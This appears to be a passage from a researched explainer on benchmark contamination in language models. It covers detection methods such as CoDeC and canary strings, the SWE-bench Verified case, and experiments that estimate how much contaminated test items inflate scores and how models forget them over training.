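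For each item x, the program computes the average log-probability of the item's tokens, first with the item alone and then with another random item from the same benchmark in front of it. The change is:

Δ(x) = log-probability with the example − log-probability without it

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. If adding an example makes 850 of 1,000 items harder to predict, the score is 85%. The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning of contamination and scores below 60% as generally showing no evidence of it. They advise comparing several models on the same benchmark, because even a clean model can score fairly high on a very varied benchmark.

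CoDeC was tested on 13 models with known training data, using some datasets that the models had trained on and others that were too new for them to have seen. Given a random pair of one seen and one unseen dataset, CoDeC scored the seen one higher 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods. But most of the seen datasets were large collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, so this result doesn't show how well CoDeC would detect a benchmark of 500 items that occurred a few times in trillions of tokens.

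A test with annual mathematics competitions came closer to that situation. For six models, the median score was 5 to 15 percentage points higher on competitions held before the training cut-off than on later ones. A difference of that size could easily leave a contaminated benchmark well below the 80% threshold.

Alibaba's filter looks more effective when judged by CoDeC than by the MATH-500 completions. Qwen2.5 scored 100% on the training portion of GSM8K, which Alibaba had included on purpose, and 27% on the test portion. Zawalski and colleagues take this as a sign that the company had removed the overlap. That is plausible, though in another of their experiments, a model trained on some MMLU questions also scored high on MMLU questions it had not seen. If the method responds to a benchmark's general style, the low score on the GSM8K test portion is surprising, and they don't explain the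 difference.

The largest models tended to have the lowest scores. The researchers suspect that large models rely less on memorisation, whether or not their training data overlaps with the benchmark. If so, a low score for a large model can't show that its developer removed the test items.

Post-training can also cause false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. The researchers found that training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text, because it kept predicting that the passage would end and a dialogue would begin. Its predictions got worse even when the example was identical to the item. The test therefore needs a comparison with a dataset that the model cannot have seen, because a single high score would otherwise have looked like proof of contamination.

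### Canary strings

A researcher can test for a canary string by giving the model the start of the string, or the standard notice that surrounds it, and checking whether the model produces the rest. The string is a long random code, so a model has practically no chance of guessing it. If the code has 32 hexadecimal digits and the prompt includes half of them, there are 16¹⁶ possible endings, or about 18 billion billion.

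A correct completion of a canary string shows that the model trained on text containing the string, but not that the text contained any test items, because people also print canary strings in papers, filtering programs and discussions of contamination. The model's answers to the benchmark's tasks don't show this either, since the string has nothing to do with how to solve them.

A model's failure to reproduce the canary string can also be misleading. A filter that deletes documents containing the string, like Anthropic's, removes the text from which a model could learn the string but leaves any copies of test items that don't include it. The better the filter works, the less an outsider can learn from the canary test about those copies.

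### SWE-bench Verified and recalled solutions

For programming benchmarks, testers can check whether a model recalls the reference solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on problems reported in public Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the project's code and the report and must write a fix, which a program then tests. Brand and Denain reviewed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI and rated its contamination risk as high.

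OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In February 2026, it advised developers to stop using the benchmark, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). For at least some tasks, each leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix or specific details of the problem statement word for word. OpenAI concluded that all of them had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. According to The Decoder, the models that reproduced original fixes were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

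Recalling a fix is stronger evidence of exposure if the fix is long or includes arbitrary choices, such as the wording of an error message. Two good programmers could independently write the same one-line correction. Word-for-word details from the problem statement are harder to explain without exposure, unless the tester included them in the prompt. Neither result shows how many tasks a model solved from memory, so neither can be used to correct its score.

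OpenAI also had a reason unrelated to training data. It audited 27.6% of the 500 tasks, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that remembers the original fix has an unfair advantage on these tasks, because its solution will satisfy requirements that the problem statement may not mention. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With so many faulty tests, further gains might reflect better recall more than better programming.

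The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better than they are. This is possible, but OpenAI's finding counted against its own model too.

The case shows why public code is hard to decontaminate. After programmers accept a fix, it becomes part of the project, so every later copy of the code contains the answer to the task. Deleting the benchmark's own files from the training data leaves those copies in place. Xu and colleagues found at most one SWE-bench item in each of their web corpora, but for most benchmarks they searched only for the question. To remove the answers reliably, a developer would have to exclude the affected projects or use only versions from before each fix, and would also have to find other programmers' copies.

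Developers have good reason to keep this material, because records of real repairs teach a model to repair software. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on whole repositories, commit histories (records of each change) and problem reports paired with their fixes. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that this stage raised the model's SWE-bench Verified score from 48.4% to 61.8% in one test set-up. Its score on DeepSWE, which uses newly written tasks, also rose from 6.4% to 10.4%, so at least part of the improvement was probably real skill. The two increases can't show how much of the rest came from fixes the model had already seen.

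OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, but its creators also took them from the history of software projects, some of which are public. OpenAI later reported that the success rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models did improve quickly at programming during that time, but the public tasks carry the same risk of contamination as those they replaced, and the scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from each.

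## Estimating how much the remaining test data raises scores

Finding test items in the training data doesn't show how many points they added to the score. A simple formula gives a first estimate. Suppose a share f of the test items is contaminated, and training on them makes the model g percentage points more likely to answer each one correctly. If the other items are unaffected, the score rises by:

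rise in score = f × g

No item can gain more than 100 points, so the overall score can rise by at most f, the share of items that are contaminated. NVIDIA's filter matched 6% of the items before removal. If that share is contaminated, the score rises by at most 6 points. The rise is usually much smaller, because the model would have solved some of those items anyway. If the model solves 80% of equally hard clean items, a contaminated item can gain only 20 points on average, and the score rises by at most 1.2 points.

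To get past this limit, researchers have to estimate g or measure the rise in scores directly. They can compare scores on the clean items with scores on the whole test, retrain the model without the matches, plant test items in the training data, or write a new test.

### Comparing the full score with the clean subset

The cheapest method needs only the model's existing answers and a list of flagged items. The full score is a weighted average of the scores on flagged and clean items, so:

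full score − clean score = f × (flagged score − clean score)

On PIQA, for example, 28.6% of items were flagged for GPT-3. The model scored 10.6 points higher on those items than on the rest, which explains why its score on the full benchmark was 3 points higher than its score on the unflagged items alone.

This difference measures contamination only if the flagged and clean items would be equally hard for a model that had seen neither. Often they aren't. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, perhaps because more people write about simple tasks.

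Evaluators can correct for differences in difficulty between the flagged items and the rest by testing a model known to be clean. If that model scores 6 points higher on the flagged items and the suspect model scores 10 points higher, contamination explains at most about 4 points of the suspect model's gap. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-3 with a smaller version was a weak form of this check because both had trained on the same data.

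The items in the clean subset must also be uncontaminated. If semantic duplicates count as contamination, MBPP has no clean subset for Olmo 3, because every MBPP item had a semantic duplicate in the training data.

This method can produce large estimates. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta estimated a possible gain for Llama 3 of up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. These estimates are probably on the high side, because Meta chose its overlap thresholds to maximise the difference.

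Kim and colleagues used the method to compare two models on the same test items, which mostly avoids the problem of difficulty because hard or easy items affect both scores. They were testing whether choosing training documents with vocabulary similar to the benchmarks' improves a model. On seven benchmarks, a model trained on such documents from DCLM scored 4.13 points higher than one trained on a random selection. After they dropped the 161 test items (out of 36,934) that shared a 13-gram with the corpus, the difference was 4.16 points.

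### Removing the matches and training again

A more direct method is to train one model on the original data and another on the same data with the matches removed. The comparison is valid if the filter finds the contamination and the two runs otherwise differ only by chance. Training a second model is too expensive for the largest models, but researchers have done it with small ones.

To estimate how much the remaining test data raised scores, Kim and colleagues deleted 0.13% of the DCLM documents and retrained their three 1.34-billion-parameter models, each on 70 billion tokens. The models differed in how the researchers had selected their training documents.

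| Selection of documents | Average accuracy before removal | After removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary closest to the benchmarks | 62.4% | 62.2% |
| Random | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| An older method based on word pairs | 59.4% | 59.9% |

All three changes are within the usual variation between runs, which is about half a point. The first model's lead over the random one fell from 4.13 to 3.40 points, but this drop could also be due to chance.

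The experiment could hardly have found a large effect, because so few test items had matches. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, and 65 of the 161 matched items came from SciQ, which has only 1,000 items. Even if the models had gone from always getting the matched items wrong to always getting them right, the average would have risen by only about 1.2 points. The models already answered about 90% of SciQ correctly, so the real limit was lower. The result is good evidence that word-for-word overlap didn't inflate these particular scores, but it is weak evidence about a benchmark with many copies in the training data.

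*MultiSynt/MT* describes a similar experiment. Its developers trained two models with 0.6 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English web text, one with decontamination and one without. The models' scores on five benchmarks stayed close throughout training, and neither was consistently ahead.

This test was also weak. The filter flagged 34,969 of 155 million documents, or about 0.02%, although the paper's figure is 0.0002%. About two thirds of the flagged documents matched BoolQ, which was not one of the five benchmarks. Among the five, HellaSwag had 3,034 matches and the other four had only 269 in total. The filter also kept documents whose matching n-grams occurred 10 or more times in the corpus, so both models may have trained on the most widely copied test items.

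### Planting test items on purpose

Researchers can also add test items to clean training data and measure the effect on scores. They then know which items the model saw and how often. To apply the result to a real model, they have to assume that the copies they added resemble those in that model's training data in wording, number and timing.

Bordt and colleagues did this with seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training data and inserted other groups of questions, with their correct answers, at random positions 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount the "Chinchilla" scaling law recommends for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The table shows accuracy on each group of questions.

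| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test data in the training text raised scores by 6 to 16 points. The researchers estimate from the 774-million-parameter model's result that a single copy could add as much as 3 points. One copy of 10,000 questions would be about 0.003% of that model's training text.

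In this experiment, contamination helped only with the questions the model had seen, as the formula assumes. A heavily contaminated model scored over 97% on those questions but 42.2% on the held-out ones, where a clean model scored 41.9%. The researchers had first removed near-duplicate questions, which were common within and across the benchmarks and would have leaked answers between the two groups.

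*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with the same questions and also finds that the effect grows with the number of copies. Its authors suspect that one of their results came from differences between the groups of questions, not from contamination. Planting items therefore doesn't entirely remove the problem of unequal difficulty unless researchers also test a clean model on each group.

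The effect looks very different when the model has to write out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted up to 3,162 copies of the whole MATH test set in the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Scores stayed near those of models trained without any copies when there were 10 copies or fewer, but jumped to nearly the maximum at about 100. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text.

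Contamination raises scores more easily on multiple-choice questions because the model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, whereas reciting a solution means reproducing up to about 2,000 tokens of memorised text. But even one copy made the reference solutions more predictable to nearly all the models than unlimited training on clean data would have, by the researchers' estimate. A score that hasn't risen is therefore weak evidence that a model didn't learn from the test.

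The rise also depends on the temperature at which the tester runs the model. At a temperature of 0, the model always outputs the most probable token, and higher temperatures make its output more random. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. One wrong token can stop the model from reproducing a solution it has memorised but can't work out for itself.

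### Writing a new version of the test

Outsiders who can't retrain a model can write new items like the old ones and compare the model's scores on the two sets. This works if the two sets are equally hard. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote GSM1k, about 1,200 problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. This suggests that the new problems weren't much harder, since a harder test would probably have lowered the strongest models' scores too.

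Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 using models whose contamination they knew. They made two new versions of the MATH test, one with the problems reworded and one with the numbers changed. No model scored above 0.04% on either version, even after training on 316 copies of the original. Nearly all of the contaminated models' success on the original test therefore came from memorisation.

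Rewording a test would work less well for larger models. In Yang and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded MMLU questions did much better on the originals, so training on the originals could probably also raise its score on a reworded test. Changing the numbers or writing new problems is safer. But even a new test can underestimate how much training on the old items raises scores, if that training also makes a model better at other questions in the same style.

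### When seen items raise the score on unseen ones

Spiesberger and colleagues found evidence of that effect in finetuning experiments. They split MuSR, the set of murder mysteries, into two halves of 125 items. They trained Olmo 3 on either exact or semantic duplicates of one half, with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to about 87% on each half with either kind of duplicate.

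Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Training on exact duplicates of half of MBPP raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen items and 2.4 on the unseen ones, while semantic duplicates raised them by 8.7 and 7.2. On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates added 11.5 points on seen items and 6.5 on unseen ones, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered the score. The ZebraLogic figures are hard to interpret because the model had already trained on about half of the test.

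The researchers then tried to use a realistic amount of contamination. In their search of Olmo 3's data, about 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP item were semantic duplicates, which suggests about 4 duplicates per item in every 10,000 training examples. They wrote four semantic duplicates of each of the 125 seen MuSR items and put these 500 texts into a finetuning set of 10,000 examples. A clean run used ordinary examples in their place.

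The table shows how far the contaminated model was ahead of the clean one after ten passes through the data.

| Base model | Lead on seen items | Lead on unseen items | The clean model on unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | Fell 6.4 points between passes 5 and 10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points | Gained 7.8 points from finetuning |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points | Gained 8.2 points from finetuning |

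The formula f × g fails here because it assumes that uncontaminated items gain nothing. Half of the test was contaminated, and those items gained 16.9 points in Olmo 3, so the formula gives a rise of about 8.5 points. The actual difference over the whole test was about 14.2 points. If 6% of a benchmark were contaminated and the other 94% gained 7 points each, the uncontaminated items alone would raise the score by 6.6 points, more than the supposed maximum of 6. Nobody has shown that contaminating so few items has such a wide effect, since these experiments contaminated half the test.

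Comparing the full score with the score on the clean subset would also have missed most of this rise, because the score on those unseen items had risen too. If both halves were equally hard, the full score would be only about 2.8 points above the score on unseen items. A new set of murder mysteries written in the same style could have the same problem.

The Olmo result is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the 11.4-point gap came from a drop in the clean model's score. After five passes, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same on unseen items, but the clean model then fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Training on exact duplicates led to a score of 51.2% on unseen items, almost the same as the clean model's, though the difference between exact and semantic duplicates could be chance.

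The Qwen replications are more convincing because their clean models improved and the contaminated models still scored higher. With Qwen3.5, the contaminated model already led by 12.6 points on unseen items after five passes. Exact and semantic duplicates had similar effects on unseen items in both Qwen models.

But the amount of contamination was realistic only in a narrow sense. The duplication rate for each item came from MBPP, whose short exercises are common in ordinary code, while Olmo 3's post-training data contained no duplicates of MuSR. Because the researchers duplicated all 125 items at once, the duplicates made up 5% of the finetuning data. After ten passes, the model had been trained on duplicates of each of these items about 40 times.

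It's also unclear whether the gains on unseen items are a distortion or an ordinary result of practice. Spiesberger and colleagues call them shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improves on the rest of the benchmark but not on related tests. Their comparison tests are weak evidence for this. For MuSR they used TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, but Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing would score about 24%. A model that can barely do a test may not show any improvement on it. The contaminated Qwen3 model did improve modestly on TrueDetective.

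For ZebraLogic, the researchers used ARC-Challenge as the comparison test. It consists of science questions, so a model that improved at logic might not score higher on it. On HumanEval, the comparison test for MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised Olmo 3's score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which suggests the model had learned some programming that carried over to another benchmark. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison tests are imperfect.

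They also trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate texts closest to MuSR, and its score barely changed. But the corpus contained nothing much like a MuSR puzzle, so the result doesn't show whether legitimate practice on similar puzzles would have helped. Finetuning another model on newly written mysteries, unrelated to any test item, would be a fairer comparison.

### Forgetting during long training runs

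These finetuned models were all tested immediately after training on the duplicates. Bordt and colleagues studied what happens when training continues. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla amount of text and inserted the test questions only between the first and second multiples. After one more multiple of clean text, the model still scored clearly higher on the inserted questions, but after five more this advantage was gone, even for questions inserted 144 times.

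The model needed new text to forget completely. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank but never disappeared.

The researchers also tested larger models by continuing to train two partly trained versions of earlier OLMo models. Adding four copies of each question from four benchmarks to the training data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by an average of 17 points. Continuing through 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. The gain was no longer significant on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, and about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA. The model with about 1 billion parameters lost its gain at a similar rate after the researchers adjusted for size, with the larger model needing about 5.9 times as many tokens.

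*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* reports the same tendency for tests in which the model writes its answer. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models were pretrained on a further 25 billion tokens, with five copies of GSM8K and MBPP items in the first 2 billion. Their scores rose sharply, but the gains gradually disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If the learning rate at step i is γᵢ and the weight decay setting is λ, the share of an earlier update that remains after T steps is:

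w = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of an update would remain after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot test questions faster than this formula predicts, and forgot a good deal even without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues therefore use the formula as a cautious guide to larger models. It suggests that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and the largest Llama 3 model the first 10%.

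### Timing, repetition and model size

The finetuning and forgetting results are compatible because the experiments put test material at opposite ends of training. In the finetuning runs, the model went through the duplicates ten times at the end of training. In the forgetting runs, a long stretch of new text followed the test questions. Matches in post-training data are therefore more concerning than the same number of matches early in pretraining.

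Most contamination in pretraining data is probably not confined to the beginning, though, because developers usually mix their web text and copies of a test item can turn up at any point. Bordt and colleagues found that copies spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, even compared with copies concentrated near the end. The reassuring result for evenly spread copies comes from their smallest model. With 12 copies of each question, it had an advantage of 18 points after twice the Chinchilla amount of text and no clear advantage after 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

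Larger models memorise more from the same text. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies of the test data added 5 points for the 124-million-parameter model and 20 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter one. More training text weakens this effect by making the test items a smaller share of the total. To explain the conflicting results, *The Contamination Paradox* argues that a model memorises a test if it has enough parameters and if memorising the test noticeably reduces its training error, which depends on the test's share of the training text. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that extra new text weakened the effect of a fixed number of copies.

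The largest models may therefore forget less than smaller ones trained on the same text. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 10 times the Chinchilla amount. For the 405-billion-parameter version, a similar amount of text is less than twice the Chinchilla amount. At that level, the small models in these experiments still had a large advantage on questions they had seen.

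Bordt and colleagues planted only exact copies of test items, and only in pretraining. They avoided reworded items because their small models might have been unable to learn from them, which would have understated the effect. Spiesberger and colleagues tested reworded items only in finetuning. Neither study shows whether a large model forgets a reworded item from early pretraining as quickly as an exact copy. It might forget the reworded item more slowly if it learned a solution method from it, because later text on the same subject could keep reinforcing that method.
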